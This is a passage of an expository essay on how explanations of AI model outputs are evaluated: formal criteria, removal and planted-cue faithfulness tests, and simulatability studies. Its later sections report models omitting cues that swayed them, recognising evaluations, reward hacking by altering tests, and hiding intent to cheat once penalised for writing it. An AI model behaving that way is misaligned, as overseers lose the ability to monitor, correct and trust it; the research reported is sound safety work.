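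Kuhn's main example was astronomy in the sixteenth century. Copernicus put the sun at the centre, but his system predicted the positions of the planets no better than Ptolemy's earth-centred one until Kepler revised it decades later. Ptolemy's system was more consistent with the physics of the day, which did not allow for a moving earth. Which system was simpler depended on how people measured simplicity. Calculating a planet's position took about as much work in either system, but Copernicus needed fewer circles to account for the broad pattern of the planets' movements. Kuhn concluded that the five qualities act as values that influence a choice, not as rules that determine it. He didn't think this made the choice arbitrary, only that scientists share no algorithm for weighing the values against each other.

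Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, bring Kuhn's list to neural networks. One of their reasons was that two teams had given incompatible accounts of how the same model works, both of which looked valid. They add qualities from Bayesian statistics, from Hempel and Oppenheim, and from the physicist David Deutsch, and give most of them formulas. Write E for the explanation, x for the data that researchers fitted it to, xᵢ for a single item of that data, and P(x | E) for the probability that E gives to x. The main formulas are then:

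- Accuracy is P(x | E). It is high if E makes the observed data likely.
- Precision is the average of log P(x | E) over the data to expect if E is true. It is high if E rules out most possibilities in advance.
- Unification is the average of log [P(x | E) / ∏ P(xᵢ | E)], where ∏ means multiplying the probabilities of the separate items. It is high if E connects items that would otherwise look unrelated.
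- Simplicity has three rival measures: the number of things E mentions, its length in bits, and k(E), the length of the shortest program that generates it. Lower is better on all three.
- Hard-to-varyness is log P(x | E) − k(E). An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit would raise this number.

Suppose an explanation of a film-review classifier implies that the classifier always gives a sentence and its paraphrase the same verdict, but not which verdict. If the classifier calls both positive, the explanation's accuracy is 1/2 and its precision, with logarithms to base 2, is log 1/2 = −1. An explanation that treated all four combinations of verdicts as equally likely would have a precision of −2. Under the first explanation, each verdict on its own has probability 1/2, and multiplying the two gives 1/4, so the unification is log (1/2 ÷ 1/4) = 1, all of which comes from connecting the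 two verdicts.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi hope that standard formulas will make comparisons more objective, and the formulas do require people to say what they mean by a word like "unifying". But they give a separate number for each quality and no overall score. Only hard-to-varyness combines two of the qualities, and it sets how much one counts against the other. An extra clause that adds 10 bits to k(E) is worth including only if it makes the data more than 1,024 times as probable. Even this weighting is not exact, because k(E) depends on the programming language, and no program can calculate it for every explanation.

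The choice of measure can also change which explanation counts as simpler. If one explanation of an activation picks three components from a list of 16 and another picks one from a list of about a million, counting components favours the second. But each choice from a list of 16 takes 4 bits, or 12 bits in all, while one choice from a million takes about 20, so counting bits favours the first. This matters in practice for sparse autoencoders, tools that rewrite activations as combinations of a few components from a long list. Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that switching from the number of active components to length in bits solved several problems with these tools, including how long the list should be. They still call the right measure of simplicity an open question.

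They leave the weights to the researchers, who may want explanations for different purposes. They name simplicity, hard-to-varyness and fruitfulness (success on new data) as the most important qualities, but don't say how much each should count. They compare four existing methods by awarding ticks, circles and crosses from a written rubric, without calculating the formulas. They consider compact proofs, which turn an explanation into a guarantee about the model's performance, especially promising. Without set weights, their framework can show that one explanation is worse than another in every respect, but most real disputes are about explanations that are better in some respects and worse in others.

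### A perfect proof and a poor explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also give an example of how a proof can fail to explain. Their example is a record of every arithmetic step a network f performs to turn an input x into an output y. For a tiny network that doubles its input, subtracts 1 and replaces negative results with 0, the record for the input 3 is 2 × 3 = 6, then 6 − 1 = 5, then 5 again because 5 is not negative. This record is a formal proof that f(3) = 5, and a program could check it line by line. The same kind of record for a language model with a billion parameters would list roughly two billion operations for every token.

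The complete record does very well on some of the qualities. It is accurate, precise and consistent, and it follows the causes from input to output. It also meets the conditions that Ayonrinde and Jaburi set for a valid explanation of a network's mechanism. Their companion paper, *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), defines an explanation as faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the model's activations, and the record matches them exactly. But nobody would learn from the record why the model gave its answer.

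They fault the record mainly for its lack of simplicity. It is as complicated as the network, treats every input separately and makes no new predictions. It is also easy to vary, because rounding a weight from 0.4137 to 0.41 would usually shorten the record without changing the model's answers.

Hempel and Oppenheim's 1948 definition may not exclude the complete record as an explanation either. Erasmus and colleagues propose treating a network's configuration as the law and the input as the particular condition, so that deducing the output explains it. Schuster and Boge, who discuss this proposal, doubt that a single network's configuration is a law. If they are wrong, the definition would accept the complete record.

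Shrisha Rao proved in *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) that an explanation sufficiently simpler than the model it explains must be wrong for at least one input. Rao uses algorithmic information theory, which measures the complexity of a model f by K(f), the length of the shortest program that gives the same output as f for every input. An explanation is a simpler model g that stands in for f. If g agreed with f on every input, any program for g would also be a program for f, so K(f) could exceed K(g) by at most a small constant c, which covers differences in how people write programs. Therefore, if K(g) is smaller than K(f) − c, g differs from f on at least one input. This proves one version of Jacovi and Goldberg's claim that no simplified explanation is strictly faithful.

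The theorem assumes that an explanation gives an output for every input. Mittelstadt notes in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* that AI researchers often use "explanation" to mean a simpler model of this kind, whereas philosophers usually mean a statement about causes. The statement that Claude reached "Austin" by way of "Texas" gives no output for most other prompts, so the theorem does not apply to it.

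The theorem's limit also depends on the function the network computes, not on the network's size. A billion-parameter network that correctly tests whether numbers are even computes a function that fits in one line of code, so a one-line explanation can match it for every number. No program can calculate K(f) for every f, so researchers usually can't tell whether a given short explanation falls below the limit.

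Rao's result implies that a short explanation must be wrong somewhere, but the error could be as small as one wrong output among trillions or a difference in the tenth decimal place. Rao also shows that an explanation limited to one region of inputs can be much simpler and still be accurate there. An explanation can also match every output without being faithful. Carrying the one gives the right answer to every addition problem, but Claude did not add 36 and 59 that way.

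If a short explanation has to contain some error, someone must decide how much error is acceptable. Schuster and Boge describe a proposal by Anders Søgaard to choose the explanation with the smallest weighted sum of size and disagreement with the model. The choice then depends on the weights. Someone debugging a model may accept a long explanation to get the details right, while someone deciding whether to trust a single prediction will usually want a short one. Schuster and Boge conclude that the right level of detail depends on the context, so the two people could correctly choose different explanations of the same output.

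## Testing an explanation by changing the input

An explanation of a model's output usually names part of the input as the reason for it. If the explanation is right, changing that part should change the output, and changing other parts should make little difference. An input altered for this check is called a counterfactual input. The reasoning is close to Woodward's account of explanation by intervention. It suits a model much better than a physical object, because a computer can run thousands of interventions in an afternoon and a program can score the results without anyone having to judge whether the explanation is convincing. But somebody still has to decide what score is good enough.

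Outside researchers can also run these tests on models whose internals only the developer can access, because the tests change words in the input. Ablation requires access to the internals because it removes components of the network.

### Removing the highlighted words

Suppose a classifier assigns a film review a 0.90 probability of being negative, and a feature attribution method highlights "dull" and "lifeless" as the words that mattered most. *ERASER* (DeYoung and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark for such explanations, defines two scores using the probability the model assigns to its original answer under three conditions: p(x) for the full text x, p(x without r) for the text with the highlighted words r deleted, and p(r) for the highlighted words alone.

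- Comprehensiveness is p(x) − p(x without r). A high score is good.
- Sufficiency is p(x) − p(r). A low score is good, in spite of the name.

If the probability falls from 0.90 to 0.30 without the highlighted words, comprehensiveness is 0.60. If it falls only to 0.85 with those words alone, sufficiency is 0.05. The highlighting does well on both scores because deleting the words removes most of the model's confidence, while keeping only those words preserves nearly all of it. Highlighting the entire review would bring sufficiency to 0, but the reader would learn nothing from it. Researchers therefore limit how many words a method may highlight, or average the scores over several highlight lengths.

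An older check changes the model and leaves the input alone. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, beginning with the layer nearest the output and working backwards. This destroys what the network learned, so a picture of which pixels affected its output should change completely. With some popular methods, including guided backpropagation, the picture hardly changed when the later layers were randomized. It mostly traced the outlines of objects, which a simple edge detector can do without a network. Other methods passed, but so would a method that drew random dots for every model, so the check can only rule methods out.

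The methods that remained in use did not agree with each other. Krishna and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, ran six popular ones on four datasets and found that they often differed on which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether those features counted for or against the output. The data scientists they questioned mostly settled such conflicts by rules of thumb. An obvious alternative is to keep whichever explanation scores better on comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

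That only works if the scores are hard to fake. Hsia and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, showed how to raise both scores dramatically without changing the model's predictions or its explanations on ordinary text. Their method relies on the fact that a review with words missing does not look like a normal review. For example, a wrapper around the film-review classifier could detect which kind of text it has received. It would return the classifier's usual output for a complete review, 0 when the highlighted words are missing, and 0.90 when only those words are present. Comprehensiveness would rise from 0.60 to 0.90 and sufficiency would fall from 0.05 to 0. Both scores would then be perfect, but a complete review would get the same verdict as before, with the same words highlighted.

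Few developers would bother to build such a wrapper. But an ordinary model can also behave oddly on text with many words removed, because its training data contained little such text. Part of any removal score therefore reflects how the model responds to damaged text, and nobody knows how large that part is.

### Planting a cue

Deleting words is less useful when the explanation is a paragraph of reasons, because the reasons may not correspond to any particular words in the input. For self-explanations and chains of thought, researchers more often add something. The test goes as follows:

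1. Put a multiple-choice question to the model and record its answer.
2. Put the question again with a cue that points to a different option, such as a remark that a professor favours C.
3. Keep the cases in which the answer moves to C. The cue is the only thing that changed, so it very probably caused the move.
4. Check whether the model's explanation admits that the cue played a part.

The attraction is that the experimenters know at least one true cause of the answer, because they put it there.

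The test comes from Turpin and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 questions from 13 reasoning tasks and added cues that favored a particular answer. One cue was to arrange the worked examples in the prompt so that the right answer was always (A). Accuracy fell by as much as 36% as the models followed the pattern. Of 426 explanations that supported an answer in line with a cue, one mentioned the cue, and the others defended the answer on its merits. In one example, a model was asked whether it is plausible that Wayne Rooney "shot from outside the eighteen". Without the cue, it explained that Rooney is a footballer and that the phrase comes from football. When the cue pointed to "implausible", it wrote that the phrase probably came from American football or golf.

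Reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before they answer, do better, though how much better varies between studies. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that R1 mentioned a cue that had swayed it 59% of the time, against 7% for a DeepSeek model without this training. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested six kinds of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned using the hint in 25% of cases and R1 in 39%. The order reversed for one hint, which gave the answer along with a notice that the model had gained unauthorised access to it. Claude mentioned using that hint 41% of the time and R1 19%.

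R1 therefore has a rate of 59%, 39% or 19%, depending on the cue. All three figures are correct, but each measures R1's faithfulness only for a particular set of hints. No one has shown that any such set is representative of what sways a model in ordinary use.

Chen and colleagues also tried to improve the rate by training Claude on harder problems, with rewards for correct answers. The rate rose at first, then levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. They separately trained models in settings where a hint indicated which wrong answer would earn a reward. The models learned to use the hint on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of the six settings they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

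More recent work applies the test to practical questions. Wang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?*, studied quantization, which shrinks a model by storing its numbers less precisely. They used planted cues and another measure to check the explanations of six open models, both at full precision and compressed. Compression lowered faithfulness by up to 3.9%. The drop is modest, but it means that results from testing a full model may not hold exactly for the compressed version that is deployed.

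A failed cue test shows that an explanation left out a cause, but a pass shows only that it included the one tested. People can also disagree about what a failure means. A model may have followed every step in its chain of thought and used the hint only to choose between two options it rated equally good. Barez and colleagues would presumably call that explanation lossy and others would call it false, but the test counts it as unfaithful either way.

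### Matching database records

One of the most thorough recent comparisons combines removal with counterfactual inputs. It tests models on an ordinary office task called entity resolution, which means deciding whether two database records describe the same thing, such as whether a camera listed as "Nikon D850" in one shop is the "Nikon D750" in another. Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026), in *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, gave this task to Claude 4.6 Sonnet, ChatGPT-5 and Llama 3.1 8B on ten datasets. Each model had to answer yes or no, score the importance of every field in the records, and propose an edit that would reverse its answer.

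To check the importance scores, the team deleted the top 10% of what the model had named as important, then the top 20%, and so on up to 90%, and recorded how well the model still matched records at each step. The score is the area under the resulting curve. A smaller area is better, because it means performance fell quickly once the supposedly important parts were gone. Self-explanations that rated whole fields scored between 0.15 and 0.32. Outside tools that query the model many times and work out importance from its answers scored below 0.1.

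The proposed edits were easier to check because the team only had to make each edit and ask the model again. When the models edited whole fields, their answer changed as predicted in 63% to 81% of cases. For the outside tools, the range was 82% to 100%.

These gaps are real, but the tests favour the tools. CERTA, which scored 100% throughout, copies values from other records into the pair until the model's answer flips, then reports what it copied. It can hardly fail a test of whether the edit flips the answer. A tool that masks words to see what happens has a similar advantage on a test that deletes words. The results are therefore better evidence that self-explanations fall short than that the tools have found the model's reasons. The deletion score is also flawed because it measures how often the model is right instead of how often its answer changes. If a deletion turns a wrong answer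 into a right one, the explanation identified something that mattered, but the score penalises it.

Two other findings don't depend on the tools. The team asked for explanations with a plain prompt, a prompt that called for step-by-step reasoning and a prompt with worked examples. It then measured how well each model's rankings of the fields matched across prompts, using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation was often between 0 and 0.5 for Claude and Llama, and averaged about 0.6 for ChatGPT-5. The models' rankings of whole fields also bore little relation to their rankings of the words inside them. If a model gives two different rankings for the same decision, at least one must be inaccurate, however the model actually made the decision.

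Teofili and colleagues then asked each model how it had calculated its scores for 20 records. ChatGPT-5 usually claimed to have run LIME, the tool that makes many altered copies of an input, and supplied the formulas, although on several records it said that the numbers were "illustrative placeholders". Llama named a different method from one record to the next. Claude said that it had not run LIME but had followed a rule of thumb, giving a field a high score if the two records differ on it and it usually distinguishes products. Teofili and colleagues call this the most transparent of the three answers. It may be, but it is still a self-explanation, and nobody tested whether Claude follows the rule.

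Models generally seem to have difficulty proposing edits that flip their own answers. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues asked models to edit an input just enough to change their prediction. The models usually proposed edits that changed the prediction but were far larger than necessary. When the request stressed that the edit should be minimal, they made edits too small to change the prediction. An oversized edit doesn't show where the limit lies, as when a rejected loan applicant is told only that they would have been approved with double the income and no debts.

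### What the tests take for granted

When Jacovi and Goldberg complained that tests of faithfulness rest on unstated assumptions, they also wrote the assumptions down:

- The model assumption: two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way.
- The prediction assumption: a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar.
- The linearity assumption: some parts of the input matter more to the reasoning than others, and each part contributes independently of the rest.

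Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that none of these assumptions holds for language models. Randomness undermines the model assumption. A language model computes a probability for each possible next token, and the software then usually draws one at random, so the same model can answer the same prompt differently on two runs. Taken literally, the assumption implies that the model reasoned differently each time. But it may have computed the same probabilities for the first token on both runs, and only the random draw differed.

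Randomness matters for planted cues because some answers would have changed without the cue. Suppose a test has 100 questions with four options each, and adding a hint moves 30 answers to the hinted option. Another 10 answers move to the two options that were neither the original answer nor the hinted one. That is about 5 per option, so chance probably accounts for about 5 of the 30 moves to the hinted option too. If 10 of the explanations for those 30 answers mention the hint, the raw rate is 33%, but the corrected rate is 10 out of 25, or 40%. Chen and colleagues applied a correction of this kind. Teofili and colleagues set randomness as low as the software allowed, repeated every experiment five times and found that results varied by less than 5%. Randomness is a good reason to distrust a single run, but repeating the test and correcting for chance can deal with most of it.

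Sensitivity to wording is harder to deal with, and it affects the prediction assumption. Two prompts that look the same to a person may not be similar inputs for a model. Herrewijnen and colleagues give an example in which removing a comma changes the output. They also cite evidence that asking a model to explain itself can make its predictions worse, so asking for an explanation may change the decision being explained. Averaging over many wordings would give a steadier score, but it would not show which explanation was right.

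The linearity assumption fails even on simple text. If a review contains both "dull" and "lifeless", deleting either one may leave the probability at 0.88 because the other still indicates a negative review. Deleting one word at a time would therefore suggest that neither matters, although deleting both lowers the probability to 0.30. Words can also matter only in combination. In a fact-checking example from *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), the name "Rodney" matters because it occurs in both the claim and the evidence. Highlighting individual words cannot show this connection, so some methods score pairs or groups of words instead.

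Large models complicate this test because they can fill gaps with what they have learned. Herrewijnen and colleagues report that a model may still predict the sentiment of a text after someone has removed every word that expresses any. They allow that the explanation crediting those words may have been wrong. But the model may instead have used the words when they were present and relied on what it had learned about the film being reviewed when they were missing. The score is the same in both cases. A model may also refuse to answer a mangled text, which a program could easily miscount as a large effect of the missing words.

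### Consistency or faithfulness

In *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, Parcalabescu and Frank (2024) object to the whole approach. A test that changes the input can only compare some of a model's outputs with others, so they argue that it measures whether the model is consistent with itself rather than whether its explanation matches its computation. Claude's explanation that it added 36 and 59 by carrying the one would pass every such test, because that method gives the right sum whatever the digits are.

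This objection weakens the evidence from a passed test more than the evidence from a failed one. If an explanation implies that a word decided the answer, but the answer stays the same over repeated runs without that word, then either the explanation was wrong or the deletion triggered a new process. Testers can make the second possibility less likely by replacing the word with a natural alternative instead of deleting it. Changing the input is therefore a reasonable way to reject an explanation, but it can't be used to accept one.

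Parcalabescu and Frank proposed CC-SHAP, which they present as a measure of consistency only. It estimates how much each input token contributed to the answer and to the explanation, then compares the two patterns on a scale from −1 to +1. If the model based its answer on the word "dull" but its explanation on the film's title, the score is low. Wang and colleagues also used it, alongside planted cues. CC-SHAP doesn't require deciding whether an explanation mentions something, but it relies on feature attribution for both patterns, so the disagreements that Krishna and colleagues found affect it too.

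Published measures of faithfulness can disagree substantially. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) used two such measures to pick a model's most faithful explanations, which they then placed in prompts as worked examples. Disagreement between the measures affected both which explanations were chosen and how much they helped. Sun concludes from the variety of tasks and explanation types that no single measure is enough. That is sensible advice for choosing measures, but it doesn't settle what to do when two of them conflict.

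### Fewer answers to work with

Planted cues also seem likely to become less informative as models improve. The test can only use cases where the cue changes the answer, and a model that can answer correctly without the cue will probably follow it less often. If a cue changes a model's answer on 2% of questions, 1,000 questions yield 20 usable cases. An admission rate of 50% based on 20 cases could easily be off by 20 percentage points. Testers can get more cases by choosing harder questions, but the result then applies only to questions that are too hard for the model.

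A capable model may also recognise that the hint was planted. *Gemini 4*, thezvi's commentary on the safety documents for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, reports that the model recognises evaluations much more often than its predecessors did, though the evidence is mixed on how much this affects the results. In one case it decided against a deceptive trick because "I will become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper". A model that reasons like this may disclose a planted hint but not a real one.

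It would also need some control over what it writes. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, notes that an earlier model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, is unusually good at controlling its chain of thought. Nobody knew this when the model came out, because the benchmark that measures it did not yet exist. Cue tests on that model might have looked reassuring for reasons unrelated to faithfulness, though no one has shown that they did.

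The evaluator METR argued in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) that simple hints make the problem look worse than it is, because a model can use "the answer is C" without writing anything down. When METR used hints that were too complex for the model to exploit without written reasoning, the chain of thought nearly always revealed the hint. On this view, a chain of thought is reliable for tasks the model can't do silently, but there may be fewer of these as models become more capable. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025) followed two large training runs and found that, overall, the written reasoning revealed almost as much after training as before. But on some tasks that the model could manage with less reasoning, including science questions with hints, the chains became shorter and revealed less during training.

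Some researchers have responded with tests that don't use a planted cue. One of these, normalized simulatability gain, scores an explanation by how much it improves someone's predictions of the model's other answers.

### When the score becomes a target

Goodhart's law, which Hsia and colleagues put in their title, is that a measure stops being good when people start to aim at it. Training is a very effective way to aim at a measure, so it matters whether a developer trains a model on its explanations.

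In *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025), Turpin and colleagues trained a model to acknowledge cues that had influenced it, which raised the rate of admission from 8% to 43%. The rate reached 94% after further training that rewarded the model for following kinds of cues not included in the first stage. It is encouraging that the habit carried over to new cues, but such training also makes the test harder to interpret, because a model may have learned simply to mention anything that looks like a hint. Siegel and colleagues had already pointed out in *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) that an explanation can pass a check for mentions by repeating the whole input.

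Penalising a model for what it writes in its chain of thought is more dangerous. In training, models often learn reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing the task, for example by altering the tests that a program is supposed to pass. They often write about this openly in their chain of thought. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model for writing down an intention to cheat. Under strong pressure, the model kept cheating but stopped writing about it.

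Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a similar effect in a small training run that put direct pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning. The run was not part of any production model. Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often hacking-related terms appeared in the reasoning, fell by 61%, while signs of reward hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

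The 61% refers to words and the other two percentages refer to shortcuts, so they can't be added together. If the number of shortcuts grew by the same 26% as the signs of them, every 100 shortcuts at the start would have become 126 by the end. Unmentioned shortcuts would have risen from about 11 to about 46, while openly discussed ones would have fallen only from about 89 to about 80. Someone who monitored the run by searching the reasoning for suspicious words would have seen a large apparent improvement while the model was cheating more.

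In a similar run where the reasoning was hidden from the grader, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant, according to the passage that Cheng quotes. This supports the view that the pressure was responsible. These are only two small runs, but they agree with OpenAI's earlier result. In another passage of the report, which thezvi quotes, Google writes that it avoids training directly against its monitors to preserve its ability to monitor chains of thought.

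A developer can break such a policy by accident. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function, the program that scores a model's outputs in training. The error affected Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and went unnoticed for a long time. An earlier, smaller error had also affected Opus 4.6. Nobody has shown that these errors changed what the models write, but anyone who runs a planted-cue test on these models has to consider that training may have rewarded some of their reasoning for how it looked.

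## Testing whether an explanation helps its reader

Another test of an explanation is whether it helps a reader predict what the model will do next. Suppose a model predicts that an employee will resign soon and gives her short time in the job as the reason. A reader can then guess what the model would predict about a similar employee who had been there for years. Simulatability measures how accurate these guesses are. The test can use any realistic change to the input, so it doesn't need a planted cue.

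### Scoring the reader's predictions

A typical test goes as follows:

1. Put a question to the model and record its answer and its explanation.
2. Choose a counterfactual input, such as the same question about a slightly different person.
3. Show a reader the original question, the model's answer and the counterfactual input, and ask what the model will answer this time.
4. Ask the reader again, with the explanation added.
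5. Put the counterfactual input to the model and count how many predictions were right.

The reader can be a person, but most large studies use other language models because they are cheaper. The simulatability gain is the reader's accuracy in step 4 minus its accuracy in step 3. The subtraction is necessary because a reader can often guess right without an explanation, for instance by assuming the model will repeat its first answer.

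A reader who already guesses well has little room to improve. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

normalized simulatability gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the explanations raise a reader's accuracy from 0.70 to 0.79, the gain is 0.09 out of a possible 0.30, so the normalized gain is 0.30. A reader who goes from 0.90 to 0.93 gets the same score. A score of 1 means that the reader made every prediction correctly with the explanations, and 0 means that accuracy did not change. If accuracy falls from 0.70 to 0.64, the score is −0.20.

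### Results for 18 models

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families on 7,000 pairs of questions, 1,000 from each of seven datasets. Six of the datasets are tables of facts about people, from which the models had to predict, for example, whether a patient had diabetes or whether an employee would resign. The seventh consists of dilemmas about self-driving cars that must hit one of two groups. In the six tables, the counterfactual in each pair was another record that differed in at most two features, which avoided impossible cases such as a 30-year-old who went through menopause after 40. Five language models acted as readers.

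Self-explanations helped these readers predict all 18 models. Accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, which gives normalized gains from 11% for the smallest Qwen model to 36.5% for the small Gemma 3 4B. Claude Opus 4.5, a far more capable model, scored only 28%. With explanations, readers predicted just over 81% of each model's answers. Opus scored lower than Gemma mainly because readers could already predict 74% of its answers without explanations, against 70% of Gemma's. So the scores don't show that Gemma's explanations describe its decisions more faithfully than Opus's do.

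The normalized gain also varied widely between datasets. It was 43% on the diabetes questions and 6% on the self-driving dilemmas, where the gain for Gemma 3 12B was −30%.

Self-explanations might help readers only because any sensible argument for an answer would. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a saleswoman would soon leave her job. GPT-5.2's explanation focused on her having been there for two years at most, and Claude's on her being in a low-paid, entry-level job at her age and with a degree. The counterfactual was a similar woman with a postgraduate degree and three to five years at the company. GPT-5.2 predicted that she would stay, and Claude that she would leave. All five readers predicted each model's answer correctly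 from its own explanation and wrongly from the other model's.

Self-explanations also did better on average in every family, even when the outside model was stronger. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some privileged access to their own decision-making. But the advantage was only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 family, self-explanations gave a normalized gain of 35.9% and outside explanations gave 31.7%. An outside model that knew the question and the answer, but not how the other model had reached it, therefore provided roughly nine tenths of the benefit. This may be because different models use similar reasons, or because much of the benefit comes from reading a good argument for the first answer.

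Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five readers predicted wrongly after seeing it. Depending on the model, about 6% to 15% of explanations met this definition. Some of these may have failed to help rather than done harm, because the count can include cases where readers were already wrong before seeing the explanation.

One clear case was a self-driving dilemma in which going straight would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight and explained that, since the numbers were equal, it would "follow the principle of not taking active measures". With the genders swapped, it chose to swerve, so the men died again, although anyone who believed the stated principle would have expected it to go straight. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question. Each model answered each question only once, so one pair of answers can't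 prove that gender decided the choice.

Models did not generally seem to be hiding their use of protected characteristics. On the income questions, explanations were no more likely to be highly misleading when the counterfactual changed someone's race, sex or age. On the breast cancer questions, they were 83% more likely to be highly misleading when the counterfactual changed whether the patient had received radiation therapy. Mayne and colleagues suspect that models cannot easily describe how they use some medical facts.

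### The choice of questions and readers

A normalized gain of 30% depends on the counterfactuals as well as the explanations. When Mayne and colleagues allowed counterfactuals to differ in more features, the score fell steadily. In their test on questions about social stereotypes, Qwen3-32B scored 9.4%, compared with 35.6% on the main datasets. Researchers could honestly report either number because there is no standard set of counterfactuals.

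How much an explanation helps also depends on the reader. With Qwen3-32B as the reader, explanations raised accuracy from 65.0% to 76.9%, a normalized gain of 34%. With Gemini 3 Flash, tested on a smaller sample, accuracy rose from 79.4% to 84.2%, a normalized gain of 23%. The more accurate reader gained less from the explanations. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, found the same pattern with yes-or-no questions on general knowledge, where the average gain was about 31 percentage points for a weaker language model and 15 for a stronger one. The kinds of counterfactual that showed the largest gains also changed with the reader.

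Some of the gain may come from correcting a bias in the readers, since language models tend to predict a new answer just because the question has changed. When the model under study had kept its answer, Qwen3-32B wrongly predicted a change 39% of the time without an explanation and 20% with one. Mayne and colleagues rightly count this as a benefit of explanations, but an instruction to predict the same answer could prevent the same mistake without conveying anything about the model's reasons.

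A language model can also ignore the explanation and do the task itself. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict the outputs of text classifiers, including one that identifies people's occupations from short biographies. They chose the test texts so that the classifier was wrong on half of them. In several datasets, language models that were given only the category names still predicted more than 70% of the outputs correctly, because they classified the texts themselves and made many of the same mistakes as the classifier.

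Adding explanations changed little, even when the explanations were very different. For the label "dentist", one method showed words that supported it, such as "teeth" and "D.D.S.", while another showed words that counted against it, such as "Professor" and "Faculty". Both methods had the same average score of 0.712 on the biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons.

The usual remedy is to hide the category names, so that the reader has to predict "Class_1" or "Class_2" and needs the explanations to learn what the labels mean. Under this rule, the best score went to an explanation that just named the predicted category, which Poché and colleagues had designed to be useless. Telling the reader that Class_1 means "surgeon" helps them predict the label but reveals nothing about how the classifier works.

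Mayne and colleagues subtract the accuracy that readers reach without explanations, so a reader's own knowledge cannot inflate their scores in this way. But a good explanation will still look worthless if the reader ignores it. The readers that Poché and colleagues tested were fairly small models that answered without reasoning first, and stronger models may make more use of explanations.

*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) proposes a test that needs no reader. Some explanations are close to a formula. For example, a partial dependence curve gives the model's average prediction for each value that one feature might take. A program can combine such curves into a function and measure how well it predicts new data. This removes the need to choose a reader for curves and numerical scores, but a paragraph of reasons has no standard translation into a function,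 so somebody still has to interpret it.

### Correct predictions from the wrong mechanism

An explanation can support accurate predictions without describing how the model works. The philosopher Carl Craver, quoted in *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026), gives the example of multiplying with two sticks marked with logarithmic scales. Sliding one stick along the other adds two lengths, and adding logarithms multiplies the numbers they stand for. Someone who believed that people multiply by sliding sticks in their heads would predict every correct answer but be wrong about how most people multiply. Claude's explanation that it carries the one likewise predicts its correct answers without describing how it gets them.

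A faithful explanation can also be useless for prediction. In another self-driving dilemma, GPT-5.2 wrote that it had picked one of two equally bad outcomes "arbitrarily". If that was true, the explanation was faithful, but it gave a reader no way to guess the next choice. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't tell whether such an explanation is faithful, because checking would require asking the model the same question many times.

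They also compared the explanations that Qwen 3 models wrote for users with the chains of thought that came before the answers. The explanations for users consistently gave higher gains. If the score depended mainly on closeness to the process that produced the answer, the chains of thought should have done at least as well. The chains of thought averaged 722 words, more than five times the length of the explanations, so readers may have struggled to find the relevant parts.

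Mayne and colleagues treat the improvement in an observer's predictions as a measure of faithfulness, because they hold that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model. Hong and Roth more cautiously measure usefulness, and state that explanations can improve predictions even when they are persuasive stories made up afterwards. Their position is easier to defend. An explanation has failed on any view if it gives clear reasons and the model then acts against them, but when it leads to a correct prediction, many different mechanisms could have produced the predicted behaviour.

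### How people use explanations

People seem to gain much less from explanations than language models do. Hong and Roth asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions, such as whether a cheetah could outrun a sports car, after a question about an ordinary car. Explanations raised their accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4% (14 more correct predictions out of 700), a normalized gain of about 5%. Their confidence rose far more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some volunteers were right at first but changed their minds because of a convincing detail that didn't affect the model's answer.

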